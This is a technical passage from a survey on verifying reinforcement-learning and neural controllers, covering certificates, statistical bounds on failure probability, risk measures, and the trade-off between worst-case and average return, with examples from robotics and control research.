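A run that starts in an invariant region is guaranteed a return of at least the lowest reward in the region times the number of steps. In the running example this bound is exact, because every state in [−4.75, 4.75] earns a reward of 1. If the reward were −|x| instead, a run from 4.75 would score about −59 with no disturbance and −237.5 under a constant outward push that holds the state at 4.75, even though the certificate shows both runs to be equally safe.

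A controller can also keep a system safe forever without completing its task. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, studied a spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Under their equations, a spacecraft at rest at certain points ahead of or behind its target stays at rest without thrust, so a controller that applies no thrust there obeys the speed limit indefinitely but never docks.

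Mandal and colleagues first proved that, from every state in the region they examined, either the craft's distance to the target or its speed decreases within 12 steps. This implies that the craft eventually starts to approach the target, but not that it arrives.

A reach-while-avoid certificate proves both that the craft stays safe until it reaches its goal and that it gets there. The certificate uses a function V that is at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β. Whenever V is at most β and the craft hasn't reached the goal, V must fall by at least ε per step. The craft therefore can't enter an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. If V is never below γ, the craft must arrive within (β − γ)/ε steps. Mandal and colleagues report that they obtained both guarantees for the docking task by training such certificates together with the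 controller and checking them with the verifier Marabou.

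## Bounding the probability of a bad return

For many controllers, nobody can prove a bound on the return that holds for every run. The network may be too large, the simulator may be a black box, or the only available system may be the robot itself. The evaluator can still use random test runs to bound the probability of a bad return.

### When no run fails

Suppose a run fails with an unknown probability p, and n independent runs all succeed. Such a clean series has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The evaluator rules out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

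p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 100 independent runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is 2.95%. For n runs without a failure, the limit is close to 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million.

The 95% refers to the procedure, which produces a limit below the true p in at most 5% of test series, whatever p is. In the running example, about 1% of starts fail, so a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs. The tester would then report a limit of 2.95%, which is correct but about three times the true rate.

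The test is still useful if some runs fail, but the limit is higher. It is 4.7% with one failure in 100 runs and 6.2% with two. These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the largest failure probability p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed.

### The lowest return in a sample

Let m be the lowest return in n independent runs. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new run scores below m is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

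To see why, choose a share ε and let t be the lowest level such that a run scores t or less with probability at least ε. If more than a share ε of runs scored below m, then m would be above t, so every test run would have scored above t. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For confidence 1 − δ, the evaluator therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

*Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) applies the method to satellite control. It calls the bound log-over-log and estimates the worst case with the worst sampled performance. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits such sample sizes to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and to Khargonekar and Tikku.

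This bound limits the share of runs with a bad return, but it doesn't limit how low the worst return in the region can be. If the controller in the running example scores 50 on each of 100 runs, the evaluator can claim that at most 2.95% of runs score below 50. The true worst return is 26, but the claim would be the same if it were 1.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state coordinates, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses sampling for high-dimensional systems for this reason. However, when there are many coordinates, a region with a small share of the volume can be wide. In a box with twelve coordinates, a smaller box with 1% of the volume can extend across 68% of the range of every coordinate. *Training with Hard Constraints* acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't rule out a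 set of violating states, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that limits on the violation rate need not cover the worst case.

After 100 test runs, an evaluator can also bound the probability that the next run scores below all of them. If the 101 runs are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so this probability is at most 1/101. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses this idea, called conformal prediction, to certify a future run of a tracking controller. The 1/101 bound is lower than 2.95% because it averages over all the test series the evaluator might have seen, so it doesn't give 95% confidence about the failure rate after one particular series.

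### Risk verification

Counting failures does not distinguish a run that barely stayed safe from one that stayed safe easily. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead scores each run by its robustness, the smallest distance during the run between the state and the nearest state that breaks a safety rule. If the run breaks the rule, the score is negative and measures by how much.

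In the running example, where the rule is that |x| stays at or below 10, the robustness is 10 minus the largest |x| in the run. A run from 4 has a robustness of 6. A run from 5.05 has a robustness of −374, because the state reaches about 384 by the last step. Robustness measures how far the path could shift before it broke the rule, not how far the starting point could move. A run from 4.99 has a robustness of 5.01, but a run that starts only 0.02 further from zero breaks the rule.

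Cleaveland and colleagues treat the negative of robustness as a cost and bound two measures of it. The value at risk at level 90% is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. To bound it from N runs with confidence 1 − δ, the evaluator sorts the costs and reads off a higher percentile, at 90% plus

c = √(ln(π²N²/(3δ))/(2N)).

With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, c is 1.6 percentage points, so the bound is the 91.6th percentile. With 100 runs, c is 26 points and the formula gives no bound. The formula is cautious, since the highest cost in just 29 runs bounds this value at risk with 95% confidence, by the same argument as for the lowest return.

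The other measure is conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Bounding it requires a known upper limit b on the cost, because a sample can't show how bad the rarest runs are. The bound takes a share √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) of the sample from its best runs, replaces those runs with ones that cost b, and averages the worst 10% of the result. With 50,000 runs the replaced share is 0.55%. (The printed formula uses 90% where this calculation needs 10%, apparently because it mixes two conventions.)

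These bounds apply only to the system that produced the runs. Suppose that, given the same random draws, the real system always stays within Δ of the model. Then the robustness of each run falls by at most Δ, so both risk measures rise by at most Δ.

A useful Δ is hard to find. One method multiplies worst-case growth factors step by step. In the running example the factor is 1.9 per step, as with interval propagation. If the pushes in the model and the real system can differ by 0.1, Δ is 68 after ten steps. For systems in which the effects of past disturbances fade, a stability property gives a Δ that doesn't grow with time. A third method measures the differences between paired runs of the model and the real system, and adds the risk of those differences to the model's risk. But an evaluator who has runs from the real system could measure its risk directly, as Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge.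 The method also requires a risk measure for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, which holds for conditional value at risk but not always for value at risk.

The experiments used six controllers that steered a simulated one-tenth-scale car along a corridor using 21 laser distance readings. Each controller made 50,000 runs with each of three sensor models: the one used in training, one in which five readings failed, and one learned from real sensor data. Every controller had a negative risk with the training model, meaning that it kept more than the required distance from the walls, and a positive risk with the other two.

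The ranking also changed. The controller with the lowest value at risk under the training model (−0.091) had the highest under the learned model (0.122). The bounds that allowed for the change from failed readings to the learned model held but were loose. With a fixed Δ, the bounds on value at risk were between 2.7 and 3.0, while the measured values were between 0.05 and 0.12. Rankings carried over better for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, where controllers with higher risk on a simplified model also had higher risk in a detailed simulator.

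### Bounds on the whole distribution from few runs

Tests on physical robots often have fewer than 50 runs. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds for samples this small. The paper studies robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, but the method works for any controller.

Let F(x) be the probability that a run scores x or less, and F_n(x) the share of n test runs that do. With a suitable margin ε,

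F(x) ≤ F_n(x) + ε for every x at once, with 95% confidence.

The right-hand side describes the worst distribution of returns that is consistent with the test. The evaluator can use it to bound the probability of any low return. If the lowest possible return is known, the evaluator can also bound the average return and the conditional value at risk.

The margin doesn't depend on the shape of F. A common formula sets it at √(ln(20)/(2n)), and Vincent and colleagues compute a slightly smaller exact value. For 50 runs both are about 0.17. Because the method covers every score at once, its bound is considerably looser than the one from the simpler argument above. After 50 runs, it guarantees only that at most 17% of runs score below the lowest return seen, whereas the simpler argument gives 5.8%. If 100 runs of the running example all score 50, the bound still allows up to 12% of runs to score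 zero, so the certified average is about 44.

For tests that record only success or failure, they revived a bound that improves on Clopper-Pearson by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. No other bound with the same confidence underestimates the success rate by less on average. But at 95% confidence, one in twenty series with no failures will draw a random number above 0.95, which makes the certified success rate 100%. The stated confidence still holds over all possible tests, but for a safety claim about one machine, an evaluator may prefer Clopper-Pearson.

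In simulation, Vincent and colleagues calculated 100 bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 runs per bound. The bounds held 90% to 97% of the time, while the raw results were too optimistic about half the time. On hardware, a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were other colours. The certified success rates were 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively.

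### A formal check for each sampled start

A method can also use sampling for one part of the problem and proof for another. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers that steer from camera images. The vehicle's equations of motion are known, but no equation gives the image the camera will record in a given state.

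They train an image generator, which takes the state and ten further numbers that represent variations such as lighting. From each sampled start, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach in K steps, for all values of those ten numbers. The start passes if the whole set stays in the lane. If V of N starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

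V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The guarantee averages over starts and takes the worst case over images. With the study's 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 3.0 percentage points, so even a perfect result gives a guarantee of only 97.0%. The zero-failure formula would give 99.85% for the same result.

The certified probabilities were considerably higher than those of three earlier training methods in simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated driving and driving a small physical car. But they hold only if the generator can produce, for every state and every real environment, an image within a stated distance of the real one, and no finite set of photographs can prove that. For the physical car, Ma and colleagues adapted the generator with 400 labelled images. The images were grey and only 8 by 16 pixels.

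### Regions that grow during training

In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues proposed a method that trains a controller while enlarging the region in which it is tested. The method begins with an ellipsoid of starting states that a Lyapunov function certifies for a simplified linear model. An evolutionary search trains a neural controller on a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The evaluator then tests the controller on new, randomly drawn scenarios. If the controller breaks a safety limit or scores too low in a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. Once a test finds no such failures, the method stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process, taking the axes in turn. If no controller passes on a stretched region, the method returns to the last region and controller that passed and stops stretching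 that axis. The training and testing loop comes from *SMC-ES* (2026), an earlier method for a fixed set of scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues set both the tolerated failure probability and the chance of a wrong certificate at 1%, which by the formula above requires 459 clean runs. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cartpole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The cartpole has four coordinates and the quadrotor twelve, so both regions grew by about 57% per direction.

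The comparison controllers used SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on its own or with one of three safety additions. Their training returns levelled off at similar values within each task, but none passed the test. Results on the enlarged regions were:

| Controller | Cartpole: violations | Cartpole: lowest return | Quadrotor: violations | Quadrotor: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
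| New method | 0% | 447.8 | 0% | 459.9 |
| New method, trained with noise | 0% | 445.2 | 0% | 469.1 |
| SAC | 20.2% | 1.3 | 18.7% | 124.7 |
| SAC, Lyapunov reward | 7.2% | 9.6 | 15.0% | 19.8 |
| SAC, penalised violations | 7.1% | 7.8 | 54.1% | 5.5 |
| SAC, added to a linear controller | 8.4% | 9.5 | 40.7% | 9.2 |

An entry of 0% means that the test found no violations, but the true rate may still be as high as 1%. The lowest returns are also sample minima, so the true worst returns may be lower. On the quadrotor, the new method's lowest return was 447.9 on the initial region and 459.9 on the enlarged one. A single controller's true worst return can't rise when its region is enlarged.

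On hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared their two neural controllers with the linear controller used to construct the initial region. All three kept the cartpole stable from three starting positions, with and without a large fan blowing at it, and the controller trained with noise had the highest return in all six conditions. On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed with the fan on, while both neural controllers completed the course. These tests support the claim that the controllers work outside the simulator, but they are too few to bound a failure rate. Even if the six cartpole conditions had been six random runs, six successes would show only that the failure probability is below 39%, with 95% confidence.

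They also claim that the size of a controller's verified region can be used to judge its quality before deployment. As evidence, they compared controllers from the first and last stages of training. Neither first-stage quadrotor controller completed the course in a detailed simulator, and one of the two first-stage cartpole controllers failed on the real machine. But the last-stage controllers had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, which alone could explain the improvement. The other first-stage cartpole controller completed its task despite its small region. The two final controllers passed on the same regions, yet the one trained with noise was steadier on hardware, so region size can't explain that difference.

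### Bounds without sampling error

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds failure probabilities by calculation instead of test runs. Its method, MOSAIC, covers controllers that choose from a list of actions and run on machines that sometimes carry out an action wrongly. It requires the equations of motion and the probability of each fault.

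MOSAIC divides the starting region into boxes and splits each box until the controller takes the same action throughout each piece. It then uses interval arithmetic to compute a box containing the possible next states for each possible fault. The result is a finite Markov decision process whose states are boxes. An adversary chooses which piece of a box the true state is in, and faults occur at random. The highest failure probability the adversary can achieve is an upper bound on the failure probability from every starting state in the box.

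Suppose the motor in the running example ignores each command with probability 0.1, and a run fails if the state passes 5 within two steps. From the box [4.2, 4.4], an ignored command leads to [5.04, 5.28], which is a failure. A working command leads to [4.04, 4.28], and if the motor ignores the next one, the state is in [4.85, 5.14]. Part of that box lies beyond 5, so the method counts all of it as a failure. The bound on the failure probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If we split the starting box at 4.3, the bound for the lower half drops to 0.1, because a working command followed by an ignored one now leads to at most 4.99.

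A bound of this kind covers the worst start in each box and doesn't depend on which starts are sampled. But Bacci and Parker could follow their pendulum and cartpole for only seven steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. The pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also splits the input space to compute a guaranteed range for a probability, but the probability concerns a network's output rather than a whole run.

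### Assumptions behind the confidence level

The test runs must be independent. If the controller and simulator have no randomness, 100 runs from the same start give only one distinct result. Vincent and colleagues warn against testing while conditions change, for example as the sun sets, and against continuing until enough runs have succeeded. They recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starts in advance. A tester who discards a series after any failure and begins again will eventually get a series without failures. When the failure probability is 5%, about one in 170 series of 100 runs has no failures.

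The starts and disturbances in the test must also come from the distribution that the machine will encounter in use. If no set of starts is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most k times the certified limit. With a limit of 2.95% and k = 2, the failure probability in use is at most 5.9%. But if the running example always starts in [4.95, 5.05] in use, k is 101 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A small bound would be false in this case, because half of those runs fail.

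Sampling uniformly from a region, as Curcio and colleagues do, doesn't avoid the problem. In twelve dimensions, 72% of an ellipsoid's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so most test starts are near the edge. A quadrotor that usually starts close to hovering has a very different distribution of starting states.

Runs that helped to tune a controller can't be used to certify it, because training may have fixed those failures and left others. Curcio and colleagues therefore restart the test with fresh scenarios after each retraining. Repeated attempts still weaken the guarantee. If twenty successive controllers each have a failure rate just above 1%, and each has a 1% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. Dividing the allowed error among the attempts corrects for this. To allow for 100 attempts with a total error of 1%, each test needs 917 clean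 runs instead of 459.

The same correction applies when an evaluator tests many finished controllers on the same runs and keeps one that passes. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) shows that the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a failure limit of 1% at 95% confidence, a single controller needs 299 runs without a failure, and one chosen from 1,000 needs 986. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) takes both precautions in a test of three navigation controllers. It excludes an earlier study and a pilot that helped to define success, and the probability that any of its bounds for the six test conditions is wrong is at most 0.1%.

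## Reading the gap and comparing controllers

A search and a proof approach the worst-case return from opposite sides. Let U be the lowest return found and L the certified lower bound, both for the same controller, region, disturbance set and run length. The worst-case return W then satisfies

L ≤ W ≤ U,

so the gap J − W is at least J − U and at most J − L. Anyone can confirm the shortfall J − U by replaying the run that scored U. The remaining distance, U − L, is uncertainty. It shrinks when a search finds a worse run or a better proof raises L.

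An evaluator who runs several searches keeps the lowest U, and one who has several proofs keeps the highest L. If a region is divided into pieces, its U is the lowest U among the pieces, and its L is the lowest L. If L is above U, there is a mistake, such as the proof and the simulator using different equations. A bound on the probability of a bad return can't replace L.

### Four regions of the running example

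In the table below, the average is over undisturbed runs with starting points drawn uniformly from each region. The other columns allow any push w of up to 0.05 at each step. The search tries constant pushes in both directions from both ends of the region. The simple proof tracks separate ranges for x and u, as in the earlier step-by-step calculation.

| Region | Undisturbed average | Lowest return found | Certified bound, simple proof | Certified bound, sharper proof |
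|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 50 | 50 | 6 | 50 |
| [4.0, 4.5] | 50 | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| [4.8, 4.9] | 50 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| [4.95, 5.05] | 40.6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

For [−1, 1] and [4.0, 4.5], the sharper proof uses the invariance of [−4.75, 4.75]. For the two outer regions, it uses the fact that a higher state or a higher push always gives a higher next state, so no run can rise above the one that starts at the region's upper end and gets a push of +0.05 at every step. From 4.9, that run follows 4.75 + 0.15 × 1.2^t, which is 9.54 at step 19 and 10.50 at step 20, so it earns 20 rewards. From 5.05, it follows 4.75 + 0.30 × 1.2^t and passes 10 at step 16.

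The apparent gaps of 44 on [−1, 1] and 38 on [4.0, 4.5] come entirely from the simple proof. The simple bound is twice as high on [4.0, 4.5], even though these starts are much closer to failure. The motor is at its limit for the first seven steps there, so the action is known exactly and the bound doesn't loosen until later. Comparing certified bounds is therefore a poor way to tell which region is safer.

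On [4.8, 4.9], the controller performs perfectly in every undisturbed run, but well-chosen disturbances can make it fail from every starting point. Even the simple proof places the worst case between 16 and 20, so a better proof couldn't rule out these failures.

Average and worst-case performance are both lower on [4.95, 5.05] than on [4.8, 4.9], but the gap is also smaller, 24.6 instead of 30. Reporting only the gap would make performance on [4.95, 5.05] look better than on [4.8, 4.9], when it is worse.

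Retraining can't help in either of the outer regions, because the controller's regret is zero there too. Raising the motor's limit to 1.1 would move the tipping point under the strongest push from 4.75 to 5.25, and all four regions would then score 50.

### Choosing the next step

Suppose the application needs a return of at least r. The next step depends on where r lies relative to L and U.

| Result | Conclusion | Next step |
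|---|---|---|
| L is at least r | The controller passes in this region | Try a wider region or larger disturbances if the application needs them |
| U is below r | The controller fails in this region | Split the region to find where it fails, then check whether another controller could pass there |
| L is below r and U is not | Undecided | Improve the proof or search harder |

If another controller could pass, the evaluator should reject this one or send it back for repair. If none could, the engineers have to change the machine or keep it out of those states. Splitting the region shows how much of it the machine would have to avoid. For example, the region [4.7, 4.8] has a worst-case return of 26, but the controller scores 50 from the inner half, [4.7, 4.75], under any allowed pushes.

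In the undecided case, it helps to split the region and repeat the proof on each piece. If L rises quickly, the proof was loose; otherwise, the search may be too weak. For example, uniformly random pushes from x = 4.9 mostly cancel out and cause a failure in only about 1% of runs. An evaluator who made 50 runs would probably report U = 50 beside L = 16, and might wrongly attribute a real gap to a loose proof.

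The same bounds can rank two controllers. Controller A has the better worst case if its L is above controller B's U. On [4.8, 4.9], a search finds a return of 12 for the cautious controller, whose push stops at 0.9. Even the simple proof gives the original a certified lower bound of 16, so the original certainly has the better worst case. On [−1, 1], the simple proof can't rank them, and both score 50.

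### What the report must contain

Another evaluator can repeat the result for [4.8, 4.9] from these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | u = −sat(0.7x), with the exact weights |
| Region | All starts from 4.8 to 4.9, drawn uniformly for the average |
| Disturbance set | A push of up to 0.05 on the state, free to change at every step; no sensor or motor error |
| Horizon and reward | 50 steps, 1 point for each step with x between −10 and 10, no discounting |
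| Reference | All controllers with a motor limit of 1; largest regret 0 |
| Search budget | Constant pushes of ±0.05 from both ends, 4 runs; lowest return at x = 4.9 with w = +0.05 |
| Proof assumptions | The equation of motion holds exactly, and so does the arithmetic |
| Number of runs for the average | None, because the calculation is exact |

Omitting the horizon would be enough to make the result impossible to interpret. No run from any of the four regions passes 10 in the first 16 steps, so a 16-step evaluation would give all of them a perfect score.

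For trained networks, the report should give the number of networks separately from the number of runs per network. Fifty runs of one network show how that network behaves, while one run of each of fifty networks mostly shows how much training results vary.

When the search trains its own adversaries, the budget should include trying different training settings for them. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one controller often produce a weak one against another. They used 2,328 learned adversaries per controller, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. A controller that looks robust in a smaller test may have faced only badly tuned adversaries.

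### Does a better worst case cost average return?

A trade-off is unavoidable only when no available controller can improve the worst case without lowering the average. Grand-Clément's two-action example illustrates this. There is a 90% chance that action 1 always leads to the good state and a 10% chance that action 2 does, and the policy can't learn which. As a share of the maximum, a policy that takes action 1 with probability q earns 0.1 + 0.8q on average and the lower of q and 1 − q in the worst case.

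As q falls from 1 to 0.5, each 0.1 gain in the worst case unavoidably lowers the average by 0.08. As q falls below 0.5, both measures fall. A policy with q = 0.3 has a worst case of 0.3 and an average of 0.34, while one with q = 0.7 has the same worst case and an average of 0.66. Someone who compared only q = 1 with q = 0.3 would conclude that achieving a worst case of 0.3 lowers the average by 0.56, when it need only lower it by 0.24. The other 0.32 is lost because the policy with q = 0.3 is a bad choice.

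Experiments with neural networks rarely reveal the best achievable combination, so a measured cost may include some bad training. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, tried to reduce the cost by adding a guarantee to a flexible network. They started from a simple linear controller with a Lyapunov function V that shrinks under every allowed disturbance. In each state, they worked out which actions make V shrink fast enough and moved the network's action to the nearest of these. In the simplest case, the permitted actions satisfy η·u ≤ ζ, where η and ζ depend on the state, and the corrected action is

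u − ReLU((η·u − ζ)/(η·η)) η.

An action that already meets the condition stays as it is. Gradients can pass through this formula during training, so the network learns with the correction applied.

The table shows each controller's average loss over 50 runs, where lower is better. The adversarial columns use disturbances that an optimiser chose separately for each controller.

| System | PPO | PPO, adversarial | Robust linear | Robust linear, adversarial | Corrected PPO | Corrected PPO, adversarial |
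|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 21 | unstable | 253 | 1,009 | 33 | 2,321 |
| Synthetic 2 | 82 | unstable | 199 | 1,900 | 80 | 1,669 |
| Cartpole | 7.2 | 172.1 | 10.2 | 42.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 | 137.6 | 13.8 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 | unstable | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

The corrected network had a lower ordinary loss than the robust linear controller on all five systems, and it stayed stable under the adversarial disturbances. Compared with plain PPO, adding the guarantee raised the ordinary loss only slightly on four of the systems. Donti and colleagues also trained networks with a planner that knew the true dynamics. For those networks, the correction raised the ordinary loss much more on two systems, from 3.6 to 9.7 on the cartpole and from 2.5 to 11.0 on the quadrotor. The increase with PPO may therefore have been small partly because plain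 PPO was far from the best possible controller.

The guarantee covers stability, not the loss. On the microgrid, a small electricity network, the corrected controller's adversarial loss was nine times that of the linear controller. This may be because the stability condition doesn't always limit the size of the action, which also contributes to the loss. *Non-Linear $H_\infty$ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies* (Urieli, 2024) extended the theory to systems with polynomial dynamics and added a parameter that trades robustness against average performance, but its experiments were unfinished.

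Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built a Lipschitz bound into the network's structure. With a bound of γ, the network's output can change by at most γ times the change in its input. On a pendulum task, a bound of 4 lowered the average return only from −153 to −157. In their demonstration, the bounded controller kept the pendulum upright despite a 0.1-second delay, while the unbounded one could not. A bound of 3 hurt performance, probably because good pendulum controllers need to switch the torque abruptly.

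Different ways of enforcing the bound were compared on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A gradient search for the largest sensitivity gave a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant, and the network's structure gave an upper limit. The two limits form the same kind of two-sided bound as L and U.

| Network | Certified γ | Largest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
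|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 58.1 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |

With γ = 100, the two kinds of bounded network were about equally sensitive in the search, but the one with spectral normalisation scored 5.4 points less. That difference comes from the network's structure or training, so low sensitivity doesn't necessarily lower the score. With Sandwich layers and γ = 60, the controller resisted attacks three times as large as the ordinary network did, without scoring lower. The score fell only under much tighter bounds, and Barbara and colleagues note that the networks with γ = 5 may not have finished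 training. The attacks were designed to change the action at each step, so other attacks may lower the score more.

*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the training objective to maximise J − kV, where V now stands for the variance of the return and k sets its weight. A variant of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that a run scores at least J − kV with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1). In the running example without pushes, V is about 3.7. For k = 5, at least 98.9% of runs must score 31 or more. For k = 10, this threshold drops to about 12, well below the true worst return of 26.

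Their method had the highest average return late in training on 29 of 62 Atari games, compared with 17 for PPO. It had the highest worst return on 27 games, compared with 20 for PPO. It led on 9 of 12 simulated robot tasks by each measure. "Worst" here means the worst episodes during training, without a search over a region. The counts show that one change to training can improve both measures, but not how large the differences were. Setting k too high made training over-cautious and less effective, much as overly risk-averse training lowered the certified bounds on Lunar Lander.

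More recent work mostly supports this picture. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares the policy that is best for one assumed distribution of noise with the policy that is best for the worst distribution near it. It computes both policies exactly, so poor training can't affect the comparison. In ten random problems, each with two state coordinates and two time steps, the robust policy had far lower worst-case costs and only slightly higher costs under the assumed distribution. Such small linear problems are weak evidence about a walking robot, but they show that the unavoidable loss in average performance can be small.

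Results on larger systems vary with the method. REGUARD's rules did not reduce Sage's ordinary performance, but retraining did. CAROL raised the ordinary return on Ant and lowered it on HalfCheetah. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that the approximate adversaries in earlier methods can themselves make controllers too conservative, and they propose a formulation that makes the trade-off explicit.

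Many methods add a robustness penalty with a fixed weight λ. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) instead maximises the average return subject to a worst-case return of at least d. Its method raises λ when the controller's worst-case return falls below d and lowers it when that return exceeds d. The paper also corrects the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the return lost to false observations to α = 2R_max/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this gives 20,000 R_max instead of 19,802 R_max. The paper's version of the bound multiplies α by the average change in the action probabilities over visited states instead of the largest change in any state, which usually makes the bound tighter.

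An evaluator can check for an unnecessary loss of performance by training several networks at each of several penalty weights and plotting each network's average return against its worst case. If one network beats another on both measures, the weaker one's results don't reflect a necessary trade-off between average and worst-case return. Although the plot can disprove a claimed trade-off, it can't establish that one is necessary, because even the best networks in it may fall short of what is possible.

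### Ranking controllers by their agreement

Training often produces many controllers with similar average returns, and a full worst-case evaluation of each may take too long. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, ranked such controllers by how closely their actions agreed. They reasoned that good controllers tend to act alike in an unfamiliar state, while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

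For each pair of networks, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs over a stated region. It uses bisection, repeatedly checking whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by at least a given amount. A network's disagreement score is the average of these differences over all the other networks. The method removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recomputes the scores for the rest and repeats.

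In a cartpole test, 16 controllers were trained on a track from −2.4 to 2.4. The method compared their outputs for positions from −10 to 10 and kept three. In simulations on a longer, shifted track, 11 of the 16 did poorly, and the method had removed all 11, along with two good ones. For Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, the method removed all nine controllers that did poorly under new conditions. When a gradient search replaced the verifier, it often missed the largest disagreements, and the method kept some bad controllers.

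Amir and colleagues judged success by average reward, so their results don't show that the surviving controllers have good worst cases. Selecting by agreement can also pick the wrong controller. Suppose three versions of the running example have push limits of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Their largest differences are 0.1 between neighbours and 0.2 between the extremes, which gives disagreement scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15. The method ranks the middle one best, although the controller with a limit of 1 does at least as well from every start.

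### Choosing a version after training has converged

A single training run poses a similar problem. Once the average reward levels off, it keeps fluctuating, and engineers have to choose one of many saved versions for the real machine. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ranked these versions by a pessimistic estimate of their reward. They recorded how often each state occurred in simulation, which gives a distribution q, and then found the distribution ρ with the lowest average reward among all those that satisfy

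Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

Such distributions are close to q, and k sets how far they may differ from it. For small k, the estimate is the average reward minus √k standard deviations, so it favours versions with steady rewards.

The method was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The test compared several predicted rankings of 13 versions of the controller, all stepping in place, with their ranking on the real robot. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The simulator's average reward and an adversarial test in simulation both stayed below 0.25, and the training reward had a negative correlation. The pessimistic estimate reached 0.55 at its best setting, k = 2.5.

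Five versions were tested on uneven, slippery ground. With one reward function, the simulator already ranked them perfectly. With another, which measured only stability, the simulator's ranking had a correlation of −0.3 with the real ranking, while the pessimistic estimate's reached 0.9. The evidence is thin because 5 of the 120 possible orders of five versions would score 0.9 or more, and because the best k was clear only after the tests on the real robot.

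Khor and Weng also state a theorem that the pessimistic ranking is always at least as reliable as the simulator's own. They prove only that an upper limit on the error shrinks, and the error itself may not. Suppose one version's reward is 9 or 11 with equal probability and another's is 9.6 or 10. With k = 0.25, the pessimistic estimates are 9.5 and 9.7, so the second version ranks higher. But if the simulator is exact, the first version has the higher average, 10 against 9.8, so the plain simulator ranking is correct.
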